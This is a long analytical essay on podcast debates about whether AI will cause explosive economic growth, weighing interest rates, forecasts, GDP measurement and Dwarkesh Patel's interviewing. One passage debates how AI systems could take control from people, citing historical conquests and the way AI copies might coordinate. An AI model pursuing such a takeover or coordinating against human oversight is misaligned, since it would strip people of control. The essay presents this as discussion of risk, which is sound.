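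Software is the most informative case, because programmers adopted AI early and most software needs no regulator's approval. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. In a Cobb-Douglas function, those two figures would give coding an exponent of about a quarter, so ten times as much coding would produce only about 80 percent more releases. Even that may overstate the benefit, because downloads didn't rise correspondingly.

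Cowen would expect this result, since people still have to decide what to build, check it and persuade someone to use it. Erdil and Besiroglu would too, because they predicted that AI would write most code long before it could replace a software engineer. The figures fit both views while people still do most of that other work. If agents took over that work and releases still lagged far behind code, Erdil's confidence in the drop-in worker would be much harder to defend.

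## What markets, expert forecasts and GDP figures show

Cowen also argued from market prices and expert forecasts, independently of his points about cost disease and slow institutions. He told Patel that real interest rates and stock prices looked "startlingly normal", so investors weren't expecting very rapid growth soon. Chad Jones, who had spoken at the conference the day before, wasn't predicting it either, and Cowen said he was in no position to contradict the experts.

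He was applying his general rule of trusting AI researchers on AI itself, and people who study the spread of technology on how fast society will use it. He thinks AI researchers are "basically totally wrong" about the second question. Combining the two views, he expects AI to be amazing in the long run but a "tough slog" until then.

### Can the two kinds of expertise be combined?

The rule works if the two subjects are separate. If a firm has to learn a tool, pay for it and rebuild its work around it, the history of electric motors is a sensible guide to the delays, however good the tool is. But the AGI that researchers predict could do much of the learning and rebuilding itself. Historians of technology have no past case of that, so they can't tell from their evidence whether the usual delays would apply. AI researchers have no past case either, and few of them have tried to change how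 an organization such as a hospital works.

Jones is also an odd authority for Cowen to choose, because Cowen relied on his conclusion but rejected his growth model in the same conversation. Jones's conclusion is fairly open, too. In *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of the paper, Jones (2026) compares two extremes and considers either possible within 25 to 30 years. He thinks growth could even pass 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. Conversable Economist (2026) draws a more cautious lesson from the same paper, that the effect will be modest for a decade or two. Jones has also belonged to both of the groups that Cowen wanted to keep apart since 30 June 2026, when he went on leave from Stanford and began working for Anthropic, which had approached him after he finished the paper.

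A better test of Cowen's rule is to ask economists to assume rapid AI progress and then forecast growth. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a 2026 study that did this, by Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve and his colleagues. They asked 69 economists, 52 specialists in AI or AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) and 401 members of the public to forecast growth under three scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. With moderate progress, the typical forecast was an extra 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points of growth. It was much higher with rapid progress, but only the AI industry specialists forecast growth above 4 percent a year.

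Economists who accept the AI researchers' premise for the sake of argument still reach a view similar to Cowen's. This supports him, but not independently, since they presumably have the same historical cases in mind. The scenarios also run only to 2030, which is too soon to test what Erdil and Besiroglu expect.

### Why rapid growth should raise interest rates

Market prices could be better evidence, because investors lose money when they are wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that short AI timelines should raise the real interest rate on bonds (the rate after inflation), whether people expect AI to go well or badly. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to save and good reason to borrow. If most people expect that, real rates have to rise before anyone will put money aside. People who expect AI to kill everyone have even less reason to save.

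In the standard model, the real interest rate is

*r* = ρ + γ*g*

where *g* is the expected growth of consumption, ρ measures impatience and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1 percent and γ is 1, growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of about 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives one of about 31 percent.

When Chow and his co-authors wrote, real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within those decades or the market was badly wrong.

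How unlikely, though? Suppose growth is 2 percent now and investors think it might jump to 30 percent, either ten or twenty years from now. With the same ρ and γ, a 30-year bond should pay:

| Chance of the jump | If it would come in 10 years | If it would come in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 percent | 3.0 percent |
| 10 percent | 3.4 percent | 3.4 percent |
| 50 percent | 5.4 percent | 5.1 percent |
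| 90 percent | 11.0 percent | 9.1 percent |
| Certain | 21.1 percent | 11.7 percent |

A 10 percent chance of explosive growth barely moves the rate. A bond pays a fixed sum, which would be worth very little to people made rich by a boom, so its price depends almost entirely on the future in which the boom never comes. Low long-term rates are therefore decent evidence that investors put the chance of explosive growth below 50 percent. They are almost no evidence about whether investors put it at 10 percent, which would be enough for a government to worry about. The last column is also a problem for Erdil and Besiroglu, because if investors expected an economic explosion soon after 2045, the price of 30-year bonds would already reflect it.

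All of this assumes that the gains reach the people who buy bonds. Caleb Maresca of New York University built a model in which they may not, and Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes his results. In his baseline, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero, and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 to over 20 percent. This could happen if AI enriches shareholders while threatening everyone else's wages, because worried workers save more and want safe assets. But an earlier paper of his, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), found that if people think wealth will determine their share of the AI economy, they compete for it in advance, which could raise rates before transformative AI arrives.

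Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to treating growth as a single number, because economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth mostly meant more of the same goods, an extra dollar would quickly lose its value as people got richer. But people might want to save as much as they do now if growth brought new things worth buying, such as a treatment that adds ten healthy years.

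Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi measured US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields, including those on inflation-protected bonds, fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the simple model, this means investors lowered their growth forecasts or came to think that extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely. In Maresca's model, yields could instead fall while growth expectations rise. There were also few releases, and other news moved bonds in the same weeks, so the study is a reason to distrust confident readings of the bond market in either direction.

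Long-term yields rose in 2026, and real rates made up a large part of the rise, according to a report by the brokerage Dolat Capital covered in The Tribune's *AI could double US GDP growth to 4% next year*. The brokerage lists heavy government borrowing, the end of very loose monetary policy in Japan, and spending on infrastructure and defence as causes. AI companies are also borrowing huge sums, which Dwarkesh Patel and the chip analyst Dylan Patel discuss in an August 2026 episode. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) adds that data centres could push up energy prices, and with them inflation and interest rates. Given these other explanations, higher yields don't show that investors have come to expect a fast takeoff.

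A general rise in bond yields doesn't show whether investors expect explosive growth, because borrowing to build data centres could also cause it. That borrowing raises the demand for savings now, even if nobody expects the wider economy to speed up, and should mostly affect interest rates for the years of construction. Expectations of explosive growth in the 2040s should raise the rates that bonds imply for that decade, even in countries that build few data centres.

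### Comparing the forecasts

The economist Tom Cunningham has collected forecasts of AI's effect on growth for 2025 to 2035. He sorts them into two groups, "AI Insiders" and "Economists and Institutionalists", whose forecasts hardly overlap. Almost all the economists expect an effect below 3 percent a year, while some insiders expect as much as 30 percent.

The figures are hard to compare because some are for total growth and others are for the part that AI adds. Faster, Please!'s *AI's phony war?* gives the official US forecasts and Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu's much-quoted estimate. Thornhill, in *Who's right about AI*, reports the central forecast of the Dallas Fed, whose economists also described a scenario in which humans go extinct and GDP falls to zero. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) gives Gad Levanon's forecast. The three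 highest figures come from an essay by Ben Moll and Alex Imas.

| Forecaster | Measure | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu | Productivity growth added by AI | Ten years | 0.07 points a year |
| Tyler Cowen | Growth added by AI | 30 to 40 years | 0.5 points a year |
| Congressional Budget Office and Federal Reserve | US GDP growth | Ten years | Under 2 percent |
| Dallas Fed | US GDP growth per person | Ten years | 2.1 percent |
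| Gad Levanon | US GDP growth without a recession | To 2031 | 3 to 4 percent |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | US GDP growth | No date | 10 to 15 percent |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Economic growth | The coming decade | 30 percent or more |
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic researcher | Economic doublings | The 2030s | 100 percent, as Moll and Imas read him |

Much of the gap comes from inputs that nobody has measured well. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* points out that Acemoglu used the same formula as Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel but got a very different answer. In essence, the formula multiplies the share of work that AI takes over by the average cost saving. If AI took over 5 percent of work in ten years and made it 14 percent cheaper, productivity would rise by 0.7 percent in total, or 0.07 percent a year, which is Acemoglu's estimate. If AI took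 over 25 percent of work and made it 30 percent cheaper, productivity would rise by 7.5 percent, more than ten times as much.

Sceptics sometimes describe large gains as small. The Korea Times article says that if AI doubled productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, total output would rise by "only 20 percent". Spread over ten years, that would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth, more than three times Cowen's estimate.

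Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* describes three scenarios, not predictions, that Anthropic has published for the US economy in 2030. In the modest scenario, AI has about the same effect as the internet, and growth is 2.4 percent. In the substantial one, AI can do half of all knowledge work, and growth is 5.4 percent. In the extreme one, AI does nearly all knowledge work and improves itself repeatedly, and growth is 15.4 percent. The extreme scenario puts GDP at $44.4 trillion in 2030, at 2025 prices. Reaching that from about $30 trillion in 2025 requires average growth of only about 8 percent a year, so the economy must reach the 15.4 percent rate near the end of the period. Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) compares that rate to China's rise over a quarter of a century, but one or two years of such growth would be a far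 smaller achievement.

### Moll and Imas against double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call economic growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. Their skepticism is more useful than that of most economists because they accept that AI's capabilities are already exploding and that an ordinary textbook growth model can produce explosive growth once machines replace labour.

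They first ask readers to imagine how much richer people will be in 15 years, and then to work out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich, which sounds like a lot, takes only 4.7 percent growth a year, while becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent. This is a good check on careless claims about growth, though it mostly measures what people find easy to imagine. Someone in China in 1980 would have found it absurd to expect an economy 17 times as large by 2010, which is what 10 percent growth a year produces.

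Their main argument is that double-digit growth needs all of these to hold:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, and not on messy jobs, human services or scarce physical goods.
- Somebody can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

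Five independent conditions, each with an 80 percent chance, would all hold only about a third of the time. But these five aren't independent, since an AI that could automate research could probably automate much else, and they may not all be necessary.

Epoch AI has the best reply about automation. In its GATE model, growth can exceed 20 percent when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, although growth above 30 percent requires automating closer to 50 to 70 percent. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, automating 30 percent of them can at most double output, which takes about four years at 20 percent growth. Growth would then fall back unless AI kept automating more tasks. Partial automation could therefore produce a few years of double-digit growth, enough to prove Moll and Imas wrong, but not lasting explosive growth.

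In Ghosts of Electricity's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas explains the worry that automation could leave too few buyers. In his example, people eat only fish and coconuts, workers spend everything they earn, and the rich owners of the nets and ladders want no more than ten of each a day. When machines take over fishing, the workers move to coconuts and everyone does well. If machines then took over coconuts too, the workers would have no wages, and the owners would have no reason to produce food the workers couldn't buy. This could happen, but only if the owners want nothing new, the workers own no shares, and the government gives the workers no money.

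Cyber incidents look like the weakest reason. To cancel ten points of growth year after year, attacks would have to destroy $3 trillion more US output each year than the year before. A single terrible attack would lower growth once, and the recovery would then raise it.

In their 2023 calculation, Erdil and Besiroglu reached 30 percent growth without any technological progress. Explosive research may therefore be unnecessary for such growth, but without it the case depends on cheap, durable chips or very high saving.

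Moll has bet that US real GDP per person will not grow by 15 percent in any year through 2033. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a crash doesn't count. EconoTimes reports the odds as four to one against such growth, so Moll's side is worth taking for anyone who thinks the chance is below 20 percent. That belief is much weaker than thinking such growth is "extremely unlikely", and the bet's 15 percent threshold is higher than the essay's 10 percent.

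### Why the two groups stay apart

Forecasters have debated this at length without agreeing. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts. They estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in at least one year before 2100. The median was 5 percent among superforecasters and 25 percent among AI experts. After months of sharing reasons, with rewards for predicting the other side's answers, the AI experts' median was still 25 percent and the superforecasters' had fallen to 2.5 percent. The institute then had 22 people with opposing views spend 20 to 80 hours each on the other side's case, but their forecasts didn't converge either.

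The essay's writer, a sceptic who debated Besiroglu on the question in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* in 2023, thinks this is because the arguments on both sides are weak. Models such as the one by Jones and Tonetti give explosive growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, so people fall back on beliefs formed over a lifetime, mostly from evidence that has nothing to do with AI.

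Under Bayes' rule, two groups can update correctly on the same evidence and end up further apart. Suppose both see evidence that is twice as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. A group that put the chance of explosive growth at 5 percent should raise it to about 10, and a group that put it at 25 percent should raise it to 40. Evidence a hundred times as likely if explosive growth is coming would take them to 84 and 97 percent. No growth model is evidence of that strength, but several years of rapid growth would be.

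In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the split more narrowly to economists treating bottlenecks as serious limits. Jones and Tonetti estimate how tight those limits are from past automation, in which machines improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers at the same tasks. More data from before AGI won't change the mind of anyone who, like Erdil and Besiroglu, expects AGI to break that pattern. Both explanations seem right, because the disagreement about bottlenecks is itself a difference in prior beliefs.

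### GDP is an index

Even forecasters who agree about AI may be forecasting the wrong thing. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, explains that real GDP is an index, though people talk about it as if it were a quantity, like tonnes of steel. The index weights each good's growth by that good's share of spending, so a new product can change the result in odd ways.

In his example, an economy makes only food, and the quantity grows by 5 percent a year. Then somebody invents string quartets, whose number grows by 1 percent a year. People are better off, since they have music as well as all the food they would have had anyway. But as food becomes abundant, they spend a growing share of their money on music, so measured growth falls from 5 percent towards 1 percent. If the quartets later disappeared, people would have as much food as if nobody had invented them, yet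 real GDP would be lower, because the index depends on past changes in the economy as well as on what it produces now.

This can't happen if everyone has the same tastes and richer people divide their budgets exactly as poorer people do, but they don't. Better statistics wouldn't fix the problem, because it doesn't come from a failure to count free software or home cooking.

In Trammell's more extreme example, a model in which every good eventually becomes unlimited and free, measured growth never rises because people have always shifted their spending to other goods by then. Similarly, anyone can now have unlimited free copies of the *Canterbury Tales*, but people spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

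GDP works well for comparing rich and poor countries in the same year, or one country across a century, but much less well for comparing two possible futures. AI could cure most diseases and invent thousands of products while GDP grew by 4 percent, in which case Moll would win his bet.

Trammell doesn't think this makes explosive GDP growth unlikely. Robots that could make everything, including more robots, might multiply extremely fast, and he notes that an octopus can produce 250,000 young in a year. He sees about a one-in-three chance that a fixed resource or the human touch permanently holds growth to no more than ten times today's rate. Including the chance that growth stays that low even with everything automated brings his total to one half. His median estimate for peak growth is therefore ten times today's rate, roughly the threshold for explosive growth, with enormous uncertainty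 in both directions.

### What the economic data show so far

US output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025, according to Delo's *Rast produktivnosti zaradi UI ne bo dosegla ravni računalniške revolucije*. It grew by about 3 percent a year during the computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s. A San Francisco Fed measure that removes the effect of working people and machines harder had risen by only 0.2 percent in a year. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Bank of America estimated AI's effect so far at 0.1 percent, compared with global growth of 3.5 percent, though the bank expected the eventual boost to be ten times as large. *AI Won't Fix Our Debt* (Wolfers, 2026) says the expected boom has not yet arrived.

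CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* notes that the Congressional Budget Office included an AI productivity gain in its baseline projections for the first time in February 2026.

AI's share of recent growth depends on the accounting. *The Lag* cites two figures for 2025. Goldman Sachs's chief economist said AI investment had added "basically zero" to US growth, while according to St. Louis Fed data it accounted for 39 percent of growth in the first nine months. Imports can explain much of such a gap. If a company spends $100 on servers and $80 of that goes on imported parts, investment rises by $100 but GDP by only $20. Both figures concern spending on building AI, which would count towards growth even if the data centres turned out to be useless.

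A clear rise in productivity wouldn't immediately settle whether a fast takeoff is under way, because a one-time gain and a lasting increase in growth look alike in the first few years. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes inventions like the light bulb, which raise output per hour to a new level and then stop adding to growth, from those that keep growth higher for longer.

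GDP figures can also test forecasts of large changes in growth much sooner than forecasts of small ones. If annual growth normally varies by about 1.5 percentage points around its average, economists would need roughly 36 years of data to be fairly sure that Cowen's extra half point was more than luck. Growth of 4 to 5 percent would stand out after two or three years, and growth of 15 percent almost immediately. Elon Musk has guessed that AI will double US growth to 4 percent in 2027, but one year at that rate would be weak evidence of AI's effect, since the economy grew by about 6 percent in 2021 just by recovering from the pandemic.

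## How far these episodes balanced the fast-takeoff guests

Patel gave the fast-takeoff guests and the sceptics almost equal time in April 2025, but the episodes were less balanced in other ways. His guests covered a narrower range of views than their disagreements suggest, and he mostly put the fast-takeoff guests' arguments to the sceptics rather than the reverse.

### Airtime

The *AI 2027* interview lasts three hours and four minutes, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast, and the one with Erdil and Besiroglu is four minutes longer. Patel introduced the second as offering "a totally different scenario" from the first, so he evidently wanted listeners to compare them.

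Over a longer period, the split is less even, with about seven and a half hours for the fast-takeoff guests and about three and a half for the sceptics. Aschenbrenner's interview runs for four and a half hours, while Cowen and Patel spent about 20 of their 59 minutes on growth and diffusion.

The sceptics also divided their time unevenly between the three claims:

| Claim | Who argued against it | Time |
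|---|---|---|
| AGI within a few years | Erdil and Besiroglu | 45 minutes |
| AI research accelerates itself through software alone | Erdil and Besiroglu | 16 minutes |
| The whole economy grows explosively | Cowen | about 20 minutes |

Erdil and Besiroglu then spent about 40 minutes explaining why they do expect explosive growth and answering objections. The two April episodes ran for more than six hours in total, and none of their four guests argued that growth would stay ordinary. Only Cowen argued that, in short answers in an episode released three months earlier.

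### The range of positions

Cowen, Erdil and Besiroglu all expect AI to transform the world eventually. Cowen told Patel that most economists are wrong about AI's promise, so his own view isn't typical of the profession.

Other guests have been more doubtful, but about narrower points. Karpathy expects growth to stay at about 2 percent but thinks AI will keep changing work as computers did. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, both told Patel that language models are the wrong route to general intelligence, though neither thinks it is out of reach. None of these guests defended an estimate as low as Daron Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points a year, so listeners heard little from economists who think AI will matter about as much as a good new kind of software.

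Patel improved on this in June 2026, more than a year after the April episodes, by inviting Imas and Trammell, who could say which measurements would settle the economic argument.

### What changed in Cowen's view

Cowen had been less sure about AI when Patel interviewed him in January 2024, and didn't know what the net returns to smarter AI would be. He suspected that much of reality might not be "legible", meaning that extra intelligence would have nothing to work on. For example, he thought physicists might never reconcile general relativity with quantum mechanics, because there might be no deeper layer to find.

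Patel replied that AI could still make progress if the number of AI researchers grew faster than ideas became harder to find. Cowen answered that researchers' rising wages had made him less convinced that their productivity was falling. He also thought that beyond some point, having billions of copies of an AI would matter less than the quality of the best system and how well people connected it to everything else.

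Nine months later, at the Progress Conference, he told Patel that AI had progressed faster than he expected. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, had impressed him, and he no longer suggested that the universe might be illegible. His doubts were now about what people would do with AI's discoveries.

Cowen grew more optimistic about AI, but his economic forecast didn't rise. In January 2024, he had predicted a return to the pace of change of the early and middle twentieth century, when people went from the first large rockets to the moon in a few decades. US output per hour grew roughly a percentage point a year faster between 1920 and 1970 than it has since. If he meant the comparison literally, his later forecast of half a percentage point was more cautious. But he gave no growth rate in the earlier interview, so he may have been speaking loosely.

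### Putting one guest's arguments to another

Patel scheduled opposing guests and also told guests what others had said. In the April conversation with Erdil and Besiroglu, he described Kokotajlo's survey on compute and read out Cowen's remark about clean water almost word for word. For two years Patel had been asking guests why models that know so much make so few discoveries, and he also relayed Alexander's answer to that question.

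Alexander had said that people, like models, don't notice every connection between the things they know. According to Patel, Alexander and Kokotajlo thought that developers hadn't trained models to look for such connections, and that doing so wouldn't take much more compute. This directly challenges Erdil, who treated the lack of discoveries as a sign that something large was missing. But Patel went straight on to Moravec's paradox, and Erdil never answered the challenge.

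Patel pressed harder on Kokotajlo's fear that AI systems could take control from people. Erdil had argued that AI would develop within the existing economy and depend on it. Patel replied that the Spanish conquerors of the Americas relied on local labour, and that the East India Company had few British staff in India, yet both took over. Erdil accepted that AI systems could probably do the same if they all wanted to. He doubted they would, because they would already receive most of the economy's income and would gain little by breaking the rules that produced it. He compared this to the United States, which could invade Guatemala but doesn't. He also doubted that AI systems would see themselves as one group, any more than young people do.

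Patel answered that point too with an example from Kokotajlo. Hernán Cortés had to break off his conquest to fight a Spanish force sent to arrest him, yet he still conquered the Aztecs. Patel added that copies of one AI should cooperate more easily than rival Spaniards did.

Besiroglu then said that conflicting goals are usually not enough to start a war. One side might also have to misjudge the other's strength, for example, or refuse to bargain over something it considers sacred. He therefore expected a negotiated settlement. Patel replied that people might negotiate only because they had no chance of winning, as China did with Britain after the Opium Wars. Besiroglu thought a peaceful outcome was much less worrying, but Patel had the better of this exchange, because Besiroglu's reasons for thinking a takeover might not be violent didn't address whether people would keep control.

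Erdil and Besiroglu agreed with Cowen about clean water and used his example to argue against the idea that a data centre full of geniuses could transform the economy by itself. Erdil added that one well-run country would be enough for explosive growth to begin. Patel pointed out that the two men had also said AI would need global supply chains, and asked what would happen if the United States embargoed a small country that was growing explosively. Besiroglu conceded that this could stop the growth. Erdil later said that the United States could manage explosive growth even if no other country adopted AI, which answers Patel's objection only for a very large economy.

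These episodes gave the other side no chance to reply. Cowen had spoken months earlier, and Kokotajlo and Alexander two weeks earlier. Kokotajlo and Alexander did face objections. The Dwarkesh Podcast quotes Patel as saying that he "came in skeptical" to *AI 2027*, and his chapter list for that episode includes 25 minutes of debate on the intelligence explosion and 27 on whether superintelligence could transform science. But the objections were Patel's own, and he couldn't yet draw on what Besiroglu later told him about research and compute.

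Patel's February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei partly corrected this. Amodei believes that AGI is just a few years away, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei*. Patel devoted 17 minutes to a chapter called "Is diffusion cope?" and 16 to one on whether regulation would destroy AI's benefits. Those two chapters alone are longer than everything Cowen said about growth and diffusion in 2025.

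Patel also asked Amodei why Anthropic didn't buy more computing power if AGI was so close. Amodei replied that even a slight miscalculation could sink the company, Fortune (2026) reported. His caution is compatible with short timelines, because a company that commits to $100 billion of compute in expectation of $100 billion in revenue will be $50 billion short if it earns only half that. Outsiders therefore can't infer a laboratory's confidence directly from its spending. Still, even a firm believer in short timelines hesitates to invest on the scale that is optimal in Epoch AI's GATE model.

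None of the interview's seven chapter titles mentions an intelligence explosion or a shortage of compute for experiments, so Besiroglu's main objection to the software loop seems to have received much less attention than Cowen's objection about diffusion.

### Patel as an opponent

Patel has predicted that the economy will grow by more than 20 percent a year once AI labour can reproduce itself, and he argued against Cowen from the first minutes of the 2025 interview to the last exchange on diffusion.

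One of Patel's better challenges to Cowen was about a farmer in 2000 BC. Patel asked what Cowen would say if the farmer were told that growth would one day be ten or a hundred times faster and responded by talking about bottlenecks. Cowen joked that they would agree it was going to take a long time and shake hands. That is a fair answer about timing, since the farmer would have waited almost 4,000 years, but it doesn't help Cowen rule out another acceleration. When Patel asked whether one could happen, Cowen said he didn't know what the word "could" meant.

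Patel didn't pursue a more damaging point. Near the end, he asked why Cowen didn't borrow money to invest if he expected growth to rise. Cowen said that Silicon Valley had learned to keep its gains in private companies, so it was unclear what anyone could do with public shares. But nearly 40 minutes earlier, he had used normal stock prices as evidence that investors didn't expect rapid growth. If the gains go to the owners of private companies, normal public share prices are much weaker evidence of what investors expect.

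Patel had raised a similar problem for Cowen in the 2024 interview. Cowen likes to ask people with gloomy forecasts where their fears show up in asset prices. Patel asked where prices reflected Cowen's own prediction that nuclear weapons would one day cost $50,000. Cowen said an index of market volatility would rise at some point, though probably not soon. He was willing to predict something too distant for that index to reflect, and Erdil and Besiroglu could likewise say that growth after 2045 is too distant for asset prices to reflect.

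Patel told Erdil and Besiroglu that he would first argue that they weren't aggressive enough and then that explosive growth was crazy. Erdil replied that Patel would find the second part difficult, and to some extent he did. Patel knew the standard objections and stated them clearly, but he dropped some quickly and eventually asked his guests what else he should be "hassling" them about. Erdil raised the objection about haircuts and restaurant meals himself and then rejected it. An economist who believed the objections would have insisted on better answers, for example about how large the elasticity of substitution is.

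### Mechanize and the disclosed investment

Patel disclosed his investment in Mechanize in the episode's introduction. During the conversation, he said that Erdil had tutored him in history for his interviews with the historian Sarah Paine, and that they had written a blog post together about fully automated firms. He had also lent Epoch AI his studio for its podcast. The episode's sponsors included Google and Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI laboratories.

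These interests give listeners a reason to check the arguments, but they don't make the arguments wrong. Erdil and Besiroglu published their case for explosive growth in 2023, before Mechanize existed, and Erdil's timeline was even longer before he helped found it. It is at least as likely that their beliefs led them to start the company as that the company shaped their beliefs. Their late date for AGI is also an odd thing to advertise to investors who want quick returns, although their forecast of enormous eventual wealth is more attractive.

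The conflict of interest matters most for their claim that hurrying automation is good, which they made with less evidence. When Patel asked them to defend it, Besiroglu estimated that bringing automation forward by a year could be worth tens of trillions of dollars to consumers. Erdil said that each year of delay might result in the deaths of 100 million or more people alive today. He argued that someone could think delay was worthwhile only by giving great weight to the distant future.

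Erdil's figure is too high, because only about 60 million people die each year. His conclusion doesn't follow either. Suppose, very generously, that AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived. About 0.7 percent of the people now alive would then die because of a year's delay. If that year lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.7 percentage points, the delay would save more lives than it lost, even counting only people alive today.

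Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that delay would lower the risk. They think safety research, like other AI research, depends on larger models, and Erdil said that researchers limited to 2016's computing power would have discovered almost nothing useful. But a pause in 2025 would have left researchers with many capable language models to study, which those in 2016 didn't have. When Patel asked whether speeding up would make AI safer or only bring the benefits sooner, Erdil chose the second, so he didn't claim that Mechanize's work would reduce the danger.

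### Reception

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes at length about AI and takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously, responded to Cowen's episode in detail. Besides his "lump of intelligence" objection, he said he could make sense of the discussion only by assuming that AI progress would fizzle out. But Cowen expects growth to stay modest even with very capable AI.

Mowshowitz argued more convincingly that Cowen's own expectations imply more than half a percentage point of growth. He accepted that energy might become a bottleneck, for example, but an economy that had run short of energy for its AI systems would already have grown a good deal. Cowen also told Patel that authors should now write for AI readers, whose purchasing power would grow, and that AI systems would hold a lot of cryptocurrency. This is hard to picture in an economy that grows at 2.5 percent, though possible if the AI systems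 remain a small part of it.

He had a different complaint about the later interview with Amodei. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, he noted that it included almost no discussion of alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, and he thought it played down the risk of catastrophe. From his side of the debate, Patel's growing interest in economics and in how models learn on the job left too little room for these subjects.

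Informed sceptics have replied more to the arguments than to the episodes. Moll and Imas's essay is the most useful reply, and it comes closer to the kind of objection Besiroglu asked for than anything Cowen said on the podcast.

There is no good evidence that the episodes changed many minds. Cowen repeated the same growth estimate in May 2026. Kokotajlo has moved his forecast dates both earlier and later since the interviews, but he hasn't credited Erdil or Besiroglu with the changes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, months of structured argument barely changed either group's views on explosive growth, so a few hours of listening probably wouldn't change them much more.

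The clearest exception is Patel, who told Erdil and Besiroglu that over the previous few weeks of interviews he had repeatedly changed his mind about when AGI would arrive, whether an intelligence explosion would follow and whether growth would become explosive. He concluded that society should keep decisions decentralised and avoid drastic steps that depend on one view being right, such as nationalising AI laboratories. Erdil agreed that staying flexible was better than writing detailed plans. He noted that before the Second World War, the British government expected more casualties from bombing in the first few weeks than the country suffered in six years.

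This is sensible advice if there is time to adapt, as there would be on Cowen's or Erdil's timeline. If Kokotajlo is right, governments might have only months to act after the first clear warning, so they would have to do some of the preparation before it.
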